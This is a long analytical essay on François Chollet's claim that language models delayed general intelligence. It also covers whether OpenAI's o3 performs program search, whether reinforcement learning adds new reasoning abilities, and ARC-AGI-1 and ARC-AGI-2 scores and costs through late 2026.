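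Such help could make up for an earlier delay. If it doubled the pace of research, the field would recover five lost years in five years, and if it tripled the pace, in two and a half. This only works if the models are good at developing ideas unlike those they are based on. An assistant that mainly improves language models would widen the imbalance Chollet complained about.

### What a five-year delay would require

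The claim that large language models delayed general intelligence compares actual history with one in which OpenAI behaved differently. In that alternative history, someone would have had to find a missing idea and have enough computing power to run it. Bob McGrew, who led research at OpenAI, rejects the premise that an idea was missing, as the title of Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* shows. If he is right, language models could not have delayed its discovery.

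On Chollet's view, the obvious candidate for a delayed approach is a guided program search that learns its own building blocks, and small academic groups such as DreamCoder's were the most likely to find it. By 2024, DreamCoder's lead author, Kevin Ellis, was working with Li and colleagues on language models that write programs. He had a good scientific reason to move, even if one could call it diversion because a leading researcher had switched to the fashionable method. The new program writer solved more than eight times as many of the public ARC evaluation tasks as DreamCoder had, though it used far more computation and was trained on similar puzzles.

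ARC Prize was a partial test of whether a better idea had been overlooked. It offered large rewards and publicity, and its hardware limits favoured efficient methods, yet the leading entries of 2024 relied on retrained language models. This is only modest evidence that no such idea was close to working, because a five-month competition is a weaker test than years of well-funded research.

We can check the size of the claimed delay with a simple model. Suppose that without the boom in language models, researchers would have had a 10% chance each year of finding the missing method. They would then have a 50% chance of finding it within 6.6 years. If the boom permanently halved the annual chance to 5%, reaching a 50% chance would take 13.5 years, a delay of about seven years, which is within Chollet's range.

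However, only four years passed between GPT-3 and the interview. If the chance had returned to 10% at that point, the delay would have been about two years, or four if the search had stopped completely in between. Chollet's figure makes sense only if the neglect began well before GPT-3 or he expected it to continue for years after the interview. Under the same model, the boom brought AGI closer if it raised the total number of people looking for the method, even as their share of the field shrank.

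The most convincing evidence of a five-year delay would be a method that works using only the ideas and hardware of about 2020. Records of program-synthesis groups that lost staff or funding after GPT-3, or of promising projects that laboratories shelved, would also help. If the successful method needs the chips of 2026, or a modern language model to guide it, the claim will look much weaker.

Even if large language models did delay general intelligence, that is no reason to expect AGI to arrive late. An idea neglected because it was unfashionable might take few resources to test, and whoever found it could use today's computing power. A forecaster who believes in the delay should therefore allow for a sudden breakthrough as well as a long wait.

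### Chollet's position since 2024

The claim resurfaced in October 2026 as a TechRadar quotation of the day (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nine days later, Voss (2026) pointed out in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that the comment dated from 2024. Chollet does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn the figure since then.

Chollet still argues, though more mildly, that language models diverted effort from other approaches. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a later talk in which he said that the focus on ever-larger models had blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence. In a March 2026 interview, summarised in Summify's *François Chollet*, he accepted that language models were driving progress but doubted that they were the best route. He suggested that the same resources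 might have produced comparable breakthroughs elsewhere, such as in genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions through mutation and selection.

"Comparable" is a much weaker claim than a delay of five to ten years, because an alternative that was only as good would have saved no time. Chollet also put his new approach's chance of success at around 10–15%, so it is hard to be confident that neglecting it delayed the field by that much. He now thinks AGI could arrive by about 2030. If the 2024 estimate of the delay were right, AGI would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without OpenAI's influence.

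## OpenAI's o3 and whether chain-of-thought reasoning is program search

In June 2024, Chollet told Patel that a language model able to search for programs should be able to solve ARC. By December, OpenAI had a model, o3, that solved most of it. Chollet concluded that o3 was searching for programs, but OpenAI's researchers described it as a language model with more reinforcement learning. How this result bears on claim B, that general intelligence requires program search combined with deep learning, therefore depends on how o3 works and on what counts as program search.

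### The December 2024 test

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) covers the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. The short prompt contained the grids as digits and an instruction to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid. OpenAI chose two settings, one with six samples per task and one with 1,024, where each sample is a complete attempt with its own chain of thought. The larger setting used about 172 times as much compute. The table counts text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

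| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million |

Both public scores were well above the 64% that people averaged on the same tasks. Chollet called the result a breakthrough, but did not consider o3 to be AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He also noted that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could now score 81% on the private tasks, which is between o3's two semi-private scores. Narrow methods could therefore solve much of ARC-AGI-1 by the time o3 arrived.

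Taking more samples used 172 times as much compute but added only 11.8 points to o3's score on the semi-private tasks, or about five points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a perfect score would have required another 230-fold increase. Better models made that increase unnecessary, and Vahdati and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% by early 2026 at about $7 per task.

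### Three prices for the same run

Published costs for the 1,024-sample run range from about $3,000 to more than $30,000 per task, all based on the same number of tokens. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize borrowed the price of another OpenAI model, and twice changed which model it used.

| Price borrowed from | Per million tokens | Six samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (first estimate) | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
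| o1-pro (March 2025) | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

*OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives a cost of $6,677 for six samples on each of the 400 public tasks, based on the o1 price. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports a tenfold rise to about $30,000 per task, based on the o1-pro price. The $4,500 figure in the survey by Vahdati and colleagues matches the o3-pro price. ARC Prize's table still has one row at the o1-pro price, so six samples appear to cost six times as much on a public task as on a semi-private one.

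The price used also determines whether the 75.7% score met the leaderboard's limit of $10,000 for all 500 tasks. The six-sample runs used about 145 million tokens, which cost roughly $8,700 at the o1 price and $11,600 at the o3-pro price. The score qualified under the o1 price, which was used at the time, but would narrowly miss under the latest price, o3-pro's. All these figures are retail estimates, so they don't show what OpenAI spent. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

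Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost per task fell 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 for o3 to about $12 for GPT-5.2. They attribute most of the fall to running fewer samples in parallel, so the 390-fold figure is a poor measure of how much cheaper each unit of reasoning became.

### Practice tasks and failures

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. The blogger thezvi collected reactions in *o3, Oh My*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the training raised serious questions about the announcement and argued that a true AGI would not need it. Rythm Garg of OpenAI replied that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the final model had no further tuning for ARC.

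Chollet had published those tasks for training, and the leading 2024 entries had trained on a far larger number of artificial puzzles, so OpenAI broke no rule. But by his definition, a system that needs more practice to reach the same score is less intelligent. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without the ARC data, so outsiders could not tell how much the practice had helped.

Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed 34 of the 400 public tasks, and ARC Prize considered those 34 straightforward for people. Mike Bober-Irizar, who had earlier tested GPT-4 on ARC, blamed grid size for many failures. Language models, unlike people, did much worse on larger puzzles. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, solved 80% fewer of them. He thought o3 was the first model that could reliably handle grids of typical size.

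If he is right, part of o3's jump came from reading the puzzles properly, which is a smaller advance than learning to find new rules. Better reading can't explain all of o3's improvement, because o3 also raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released a different model under the same name in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this model solved 41% of the semi-private tasks at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to easier tasks first. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored under 3%.

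The released model used less test-time compute, accepted images and had extra tuning for chat. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some from the web. With so many changes, nobody can attribute the lower scores to any one of them. A forecaster interested in what customers could use in 2025 should have used the 53% score rather than the 87.5%.

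### Chollet's hypothesis

Chollet had not changed his view of earlier language models. He thought o3 added the ability to combine stored programs into a new one for the task at hand. He suggested that o3 worked by "natural language program search and execution within token space".

In one ARC task, the correct output is the shape that appears most often. A chain of thought might solve it by finding the separate shapes, counting the copies of each, and returning the most common one. These steps are a program in English, which the model executes by following them. Another chain might return the largest shape instead. Chollet hypothesized that o3 generated many such chains, used a second model to judge them, and pursued the better ones.

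Chollet speculated that o3's process might resemble Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. Such a search builds a tree of possible next steps, estimates how promising each branch is and spends more effort on the best ones. He believed this explained the cost, since the system would have to explore an enormous number of paths and back out of many of them.

He also pointed out two ways in which o3 fell short of the guided program search he had proposed as the best path to AGI. First, its programs were written in English, which a computer cannot run, so another model had to judge them and might judge them wrongly on unfamiliar tasks. Second, o3 relied on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

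### OpenAI's account

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and that o3 came from scaling up the same training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports the same explanation. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* infers from an OpenAI chart that the final o3 used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1.

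According to OpenAI, the decisive change from earlier GPT models was in how it trained the network. This conflicts with Chollet's remark that the improvement over those models "proves that architecture is everything", though he was right that scaling up GPT-4's approach had not produced such scores.

The token counts support OpenAI's account. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, estimates that o3 used about 78,000 tokens per sample, a plausible length for a single chain of thought. The estimate takes the cost of about $5,000 per task on ARC Prize's chart, which would buy some 80 million tokens at o1's price, and divides those tokens among 1,024 samples. People had guessed that o3 was doing an elaborate search because 80 million tokens is far too many for one chain.

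According to ARC Prize's token counts, each sample on the semi-private tasks averaged about 56,000 tokens at both compute settings. The extra compute therefore went into more attempts of the same length, not a deeper search within each attempt. Sample length did vary on the public tasks, but it fell from about 46,000 tokens at the smaller setting to 23,000 at the larger.

ARC Prize did not say how the system got its answers from the samples. Interconnects infers that it submitted the most common answers, because OpenAI's charts for o1 had shown majority votes over 64 samples.

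Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argues that o1's search took place during training, because reinforcement learning is itself a search for chains of thought that reach correct answers. The finished model then writes one chain at a time. The newsletter had previously guessed that o1 searched at test time. DeepSeek could not get tree search to work for its own reasoning model, which is another reason to doubt that o3 used it.

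OpenAI's staff knew how o3 worked but had commercial reasons to say little. Their statements and the token counts together make it unlikely that o3 ran a tree search with a separate evaluator.

### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek's models let outsiders examine the training more closely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, and R1 with human-selected examples of reasoning as well. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compares both with OpenAI's models on the semi-private tasks.

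| System | Score | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5% | 7,000 |
| o1, medium setting | 31% | 13,000 |
| o1, high setting | 35% | 22,000 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million |

The analysis labels the o3 preview "search + sampling" and the rest "no search". The "search" label for o3 repeats Chollet's conjecture and is not independent evidence for it.

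R1-Zero undermines Chollet's point about human-labelled reasoning. It scored almost as well as R1 on ARC, and it scored 71% on a mathematics contest where R1 scored 76%. ARC Prize concluded that a model can learn to reason without expert examples in fields where a computer can check the answers, but would still need such examples to reason well in other fields.

More speculatively, ARC Prize suggested that reinforcement learning had led R1-Zero to create its own domain-specific language (DSL) out of tokens. The comparison is helpful up to a point, because a model can reuse a phrase like "count the shapes" in many tasks. But an operation in a real DSL does the same thing every time, and Chollet had valued programs for this exactness. The result of a phrase in a chain of thought depends on what the network generates next, which may be wrong. If each step is 98% reliable, a 50-step program written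 in text works only 36% of the time.

R1-Zero's 14% is also no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earlier score from answering directly. Learning to reason at length about mathematics and code did not by itself give R1-Zero much ability to solve new kinds of puzzle.

### Four tests for program search

The word "search" needs a definition that doesn't depend on who is using it. The search in the earlier list puzzle, which found *sort*, then *drop*, had four features that can serve as tests:

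1. Distinct candidates: the system considers more than one possible rule for the same task.
2. An evaluator: something scores each candidate, preferably by comparing its output with the examples.
3. Execution: something applies the candidate to an input and produces an output.
4. Backtracking or selection: the scores determine which candidate survives or what the system tries next.

Wind's brute-force program and Greenblatt's system for GPT-4o pass all four tests. The reasoning methods differ mainly in how they evaluate and execute candidates.

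| Test | Sampling with voting | One long chain of thought | Writing and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct candidates | Yes, if samples propose different rules | Sometimes, one after another | Yes |
| Evaluator | Agreement between samples | The model's own judgement | Results of running the code |
| Execution | Imitated in text | Imitated in text | Exact |
| Backtracking or selection | Selection by vote | Backtracking in text | Both |

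Sampling with voting has the weakest evaluator, because it picks the most common answers without checking them against the examples. Suppose the right answer to a task appears in 10% of samples, two wrong answers appear in 20% each, and the remaining samples are scattered among many other answers. A checker that recognised the right answer would find it among six samples 47% of the time, and among 1,024 samples almost always. A vote over 1,024 samples that submitted the two most common answers would almost certainly submit the two wrong ones. Voting is reliable only when the model already tends towards the right answer.

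If o3 used voting, most of its gain from 1,024 samples came from tasks where the right answer was already among its most frequent ones. The extra samples reduced noise, but they would not have helped o3 select a correct answer it produced only rarely, and finding such answers is the main appeal of search.

A single long chain of thought can resemble program search, because the model can propose a rule, notice that an example pair contradicts it, and try another. But the same network proposes, executes and judges every candidate, so misreading a grid can spoil both the rule and the check. ARC Prize found that the released o3 was less accurate on tasks that took it longer. This is equally consistent with o3 searching for longer on hard tasks and with it writing aimlessly.

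### Models that write and run code

A model can execute candidate solutions exactly when they are written as code. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a search that engineers built around a model with one that a model learned in training. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on 256 test inputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

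OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems without the grouping and ranking. It generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most reasoning. A gold medal required about 360 points.

| System | How it chose programs | Submissions per problem | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Grouping and ranking | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
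| o3 | Most reasoning | 50 | 396 |

o1-ioi would have won gold without a tight limit on submissions, so it had already written many of the right programs, but its evaluator had failed to pick them out. o3 did much of its checking within each attempt. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program, ran both on small inputs and compared the outputs. OpenAI reports that such strategies "emerged naturally" from reinforcement learning.

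This behaviour passes all four tests, and Chollet's objection that o3's programs could not be executed no longer applies, at least when the model has a tool for running code. It also counts against the view that the search has to be a separate component, because the network had learned when to write a program, how to test it and when to try again.

Engineers still add external search to models, especially open ones. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, wrapped gpt-oss-120b in a system that generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour and ranks them. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model that learns through reinforcement learning, with rewards for working code, and then repeatedly revises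 its programs at test time. A larger model in the same paper skips the reinforcement learning but uses the same revision process. Learned and hand-built search can evidently perform some of the same functions.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

The four tests concern what a model does at test time, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning gave it new abilities or made it use old ones more reliably. If the training only made old abilities more reliable, a reasoning model is limited to what its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, could already do with enough attempts.

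Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this by comparing open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

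The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the score for a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises that rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

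Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems because lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results. Of 25 hard school mathematics problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one valid chain of thought. The base model was also likely to write the trained model's solutions to two contest problems. In contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one could solve a wider range of problems than before.

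*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this on a small scale. It examines 29 problems that a model's base version got wrong in its default answer and the trained version got right. The base version solved each of them within 64 attempts. The paper adds that longer training can also bring modest real improvements in reasoning.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. During training, the model usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, so at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to succeed. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it fails on other problems it could solve before. In their experiment,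 continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training data raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, although more problems were lost than gained. Part of that gain may still be sharpening, because the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems on rare attempts. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

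*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a clearer case of a new ability. It tested a small model on a family of artificial puzzles that called for unfamiliar strategies, and the model solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. If the base model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, which suggests a success rate below about 0.03%. A rise from that rate to 100% is hard to describe as sharpening. But the model had trained on 742 puzzles from the same family, so the result shows that it gained a new skill, not that it could acquire skills efficiently.

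Where training starts also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds sharpening when a model has already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but expansion at pass@32 when reinforcement learning starts directly from a partly pretrained model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes much of the conflict to differences in base models, tasks and length of training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may add something new at the edge of its competence.

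The claim that reinforcement learning never adds solutions therefore looks false, though sharpening seems to be the usual result in these experiments. Most of them used far smaller models and much less training than o3, so they provide little evidence about o3's limits.

Even pure sharpening would fit Chollet's idea of guided search. In the list puzzle, the guiding network added no new programs and only made the right one easier to find. A base model that needs 256 attempts and a checker is like an unguided search, while a trained model that succeeds on its first attempt is like a search with a much better guide. Sharpening would be a serious limit only on tasks where the base model has almost no chance of assembling the right solution.

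### Whether the written reasoning does the work

If a chain of thought is a program, the model's answer should depend on the steps written in it. The evidence on this is indirect. Yue and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the trained model got some hard problems right without producing a valid chain of thought in any of its samples (two of 25 school problems and two of six contest problems). Those answers came from luck or from computation that the text did not show.

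Studies of the networks' internal activity have produced mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning improved behaviour by changing which outputs the model produced, without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning at the start of training and a clear one by the end, and interprets them as reasoning behaviour that the training built from scratch. Both findings could be true, since a network can gain a few new features while its representations of arithmetic errors stay the same.

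Neither finding shows that the text controls the answer. A more direct test would be to change a step midway through a chain of thought, for example by replacing "largest" with "smallest", and see whether the answer changes to match. If it didn't, the written rule would not be the program that produced the answer. Long chains could still help, because a network does a limited amount of computation per token and more tokens allow more computation. That would explain the benefit of long reasoning without any search over programs.

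Code avoids most of this uncertainty. A computer runs a program as written, so the output depends on the program's text even if the model's explanation of how it wrote the program is misleading.

### Facts, words and claim B

Chollet guessed that o3 used something like tree search with a separate evaluator. OpenAI disagreed, and the evidence is against him. Better experiments could settle two other factual questions: how often reinforcement learning adds new solutions, and how far written reasoning controls the answer.

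The rest of the dispute is about words. Even if everyone agreed that the December system wrote 1,024 chains of thought and submitted the most common answers, Chollet could still call this a search over programs in English and McAleese could call it "just" a language model, while both expected the same results from every test. Six months earlier, both sides had likewise accepted the facts about Greenblatt's system, and each claimed the result as support for its own view.

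On the loosest definition, any model that reasons through alternatives in text is doing program search. Claim B could then be true, but it would give no reason to expect a delay, because o3 had already met the claim's requirement by December 2024. The remaining obstacles would be reliability, efficiency and breadth.

A narrower definition of program search requires executing a program exactly and checking its output against the examples. If o3 ran no code during the ARC test, as Chollet assumed, it did not meet this definition but still beat the human average on the public tasks. In that case, explicit program search is unnecessary for most tasks at the level of ARC-AGI-1. Claim B could survive, because it concerns general intelligence, and a system that practised on 300 similar tasks and then wrote 57 million tokens per puzzle was not learning as efficiently as a person. But models that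 write and run code meet this definition too, so Claim B still gives little reason to expect a delay. The symbolic notes that GPT-6 Astra later kept while playing ARC-AGI-3 are harder to classify.

Claim B supports a late date for AGI only if program search is defined most strictly, as a systematic search that learns its own building blocks. Anyone who relies on this definition has to name something that such a system could do but a reasoning model couldn't. ARC-AGI-1 was the standard example until o3's performance on it largely ruled it out.

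The reinforcement learning experiments affect the forecast separately. If the training mostly makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, then pretraining limits what reasoning models can do, and AGI may require another source of new solutions, possibly program search. If staged training can reliably teach skills the base model lacked, developers could keep extending the models without a new method. They would still have to design the stages and supply practice problems for each skill, and a machine that needs this help for every new skill does not yet learn as people do.

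## Scores and costs on ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 to December 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3's high scores on the first benchmark. The new tasks also use coloured grids and unstated rules, but the rules are harder. The released version of o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. A forecaster's conclusions from that rise should depend on how much of it came from a better ability to find new rules, and how much from practice on similar puzzles and higher spending per puzzle.

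### What makes the tasks harder

People could often solve an ARC-AGI-1 task almost instantly. Chollet and colleagues, who began work on the second benchmark in late 2021, wanted tasks that people could still solve but had to think about. People took 2.7 minutes on average. The grids are generally larger and contain more objects, and the rules have more parts. The designers concentrated on four kinds of difficulty:

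- **Several rules at once.** In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape.
- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one ended up, so nobody can place the fifth without placing the first four.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver has to stack some shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.
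- **Symbols defined within the task.** Coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key. The solver has to give every other shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

In announcing the benchmark, ARC Prize (2025) reported that reasoning models could reliably find and apply a single rule but struggled when several rules interacted. On symbol tasks, the models checked for symmetry and identified which elements were connected, but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything.

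The designers also tried to defeat brute force. They removed from the test sets every task that an entry had solved in the 2020 contest, and longer rules make blind search require much more computation. Wind's program, which won that contest, scored 17% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but only 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Search without neural networks can still do better than 1.6%. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a purely symbolic system that scored 13.33% on the public test tasks in 2026.

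ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three test sets of 120 tasks each: public, semi-private and private. Average human scores on the three test sets are within one percentage point of each other. Contest entrants see their semi-private scores during the competition, but ARC Prize releases the private scores only after it ends. This delay greatly reduces the leak that affected the first benchmark's private tasks.

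### The human study

ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public in 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. Each received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task solved. ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people had each solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts.

Because of this rule, ARC Prize lists a human panel at 100%. The launch announcement gave the average individual score as 60%. The later paper by Chollet and colleagues reports that people solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including those from tasks that the designers later dropped. For the final benchmark, it gives an average of 66% counted by test grid and 75% counted by task.

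Pooling people's results explains most of the gap between 60% and 100%. If six people each independently have a 60% chance of solving a task, at least two will solve it 96% of the time. The average individual score, somewhere between 60% and 75%, is therefore a better comparison for a model's score than 100%.

Participants' jobs, programming experience and mathematical background had no clear relationship with how well they did. Chollet and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks measure general problem-solving rather than specialised skill. But participants rated their own backgrounds, and crude ratings could hide a real relationship.

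### Twenty months of results

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize said it would report efficiency alongside every score, starting with cost because it is the easiest measure for comparing people and machines. The table lists the main results. A dash means ARC Prize's announcement or list of results gives no cost.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Average person | 60% | $17 | Semi-private |
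| March 2025 | GPT-4.5, without long reasoning | 0% | $0.29 | Semi-private |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | – | Semi-private |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 | Private |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Semi-private |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Semi-private |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | $31 | Semi-private |
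| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | Semi-private |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high setting | 72.1% | $2.74 | Semi-private |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – | Semi-private |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – | Semi-private |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – | Semi-private |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – | Semi-private |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | about $0.20 | Private |

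The late-2025 figures come from ARC Prize's review of that year's contest (ARC Prize, 2025), and the scores from June to November 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

Progress was much faster than ARC Prize's early estimates suggested. In March 2025, ARC Prize estimated that the high-compute version of the o3 preview might score 15–20%, at thousands of dollars per task. By the end of the year, Opus 4.5 had scored about twice that for $2.20 per task. The best models passed the human average a few months later.

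Most of the $17 for a person is the fee for turning up, and ARC Prize thinks the work itself costs about $2 to $5. The $0.20 for a contest winner is roughly the spending limit. Each entry can use up to 12 hours of computing time on four graphics processors, which ARC Prize values at about $50, to attempt 240 tasks, or about $0.21 per task. The table uses the same figure for the 2026 winner because a top-ranked entry that year ran on the same hardware for the same time.

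Most of the improvement came from better models rather than bigger budgets. Opus 4.8 cost about 25% more per task than Opus 4.5 and scored nearly twice as high. Spending more on the same model gave mixed results. Moving Opus 4.8 from its low to its medium setting raised the score from 62.2% to 71.7% and the cost from $1.68 to $2.39 per task. The high setting cost another 35 cents per task and added 0.4 percentage points, or about half a task.

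ARC-AGI-2 is saturated for the top models. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra are 0.8 points apart, or one task in 120. With so few tasks, a model with a true solve rate of 95% could easily score two points higher or lower by chance. The benchmark still separates smaller and cheaper models, which scored from 2% to 89% in the second half of 2026.

Cost per task is a poor measure of skill-acquisition efficiency as Chollet defined it. It covers the computation spent on the puzzle but not what the model learned in training, and it falls when chips get cheaper even if the model learns no better. A commercial price also includes the company's profit margin. The table shows that machines can now solve these puzzles for about what a person would charge, but not that they needed as little knowledge and practice to learn how.

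### Refinement loops that rewrite programs

ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop, meaning a cycle that proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and revises it. The earlier list puzzle shows why this can beat plain search. The rule there was to *sort* the list and then *drop* its first number. Suppose the first guess is *drop* alone:

1. *Drop* works on the first pair, but on the second it gives 5 4 instead of 4 5. The numbers are right and the order is wrong, so the solver adds *sort* at the end.
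2. *Drop*, then *sort* fixes the second pair, but on the third it gives 2 9 instead of 6 9. It has removed the first number when it should have removed the smallest, so the solver moves *sort* to the front.
3. *Sort*, then *drop* fits all three pairs, and the loop stops.

The loop tests three programs, where a search through every one-step and two-step program might test twenty. It needs fewer tests because a language model can read a failed program's output and work out a likely cause of the failure. Chollet argued in 2024 that a failed program gives a search little information about what to try next, which is true if the search uses only the fact that the program failed.

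Two prize-winning systems of 2025 ran loops like this on ARC tasks. Jeremy Berman's system, which succeeded his 2024 entry, evolved solutions written as English instructions. Eric Pang's wrote Python programs and built a library of useful routines to guide later attempts, much as DreamCoder had. Both systems generated many candidates, analysed their results on the example pairs, and repeated the cycle until one candidate fitted every pair. A third system, SOAR, also trained its language model on records of its own searches, so that the model guided later searches better. According to ARC Prize, SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-written DSL.

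The best-measured loop came from the company Poetiq. The loop has a commercial model write code for a puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and fixes the errors, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. It then combines several independent runs. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without changing the model's weights, so Gemini could already write many of the programs it needed, but not reliably without the loop. Using the loop cost 38 times as much per task as using Gemini 3 Pro alone. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Opus 4.5 for about $60 per task.

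Poetiq's solver is built for ARC, and one observer doubted that the approach would carry over to practical work. The company replied that the solver was specialised but the broader system behind it was designed for general use. Any such loop needs a way to check candidate solutions, which ARC tasks provide through their example pairs but many real problems lack.

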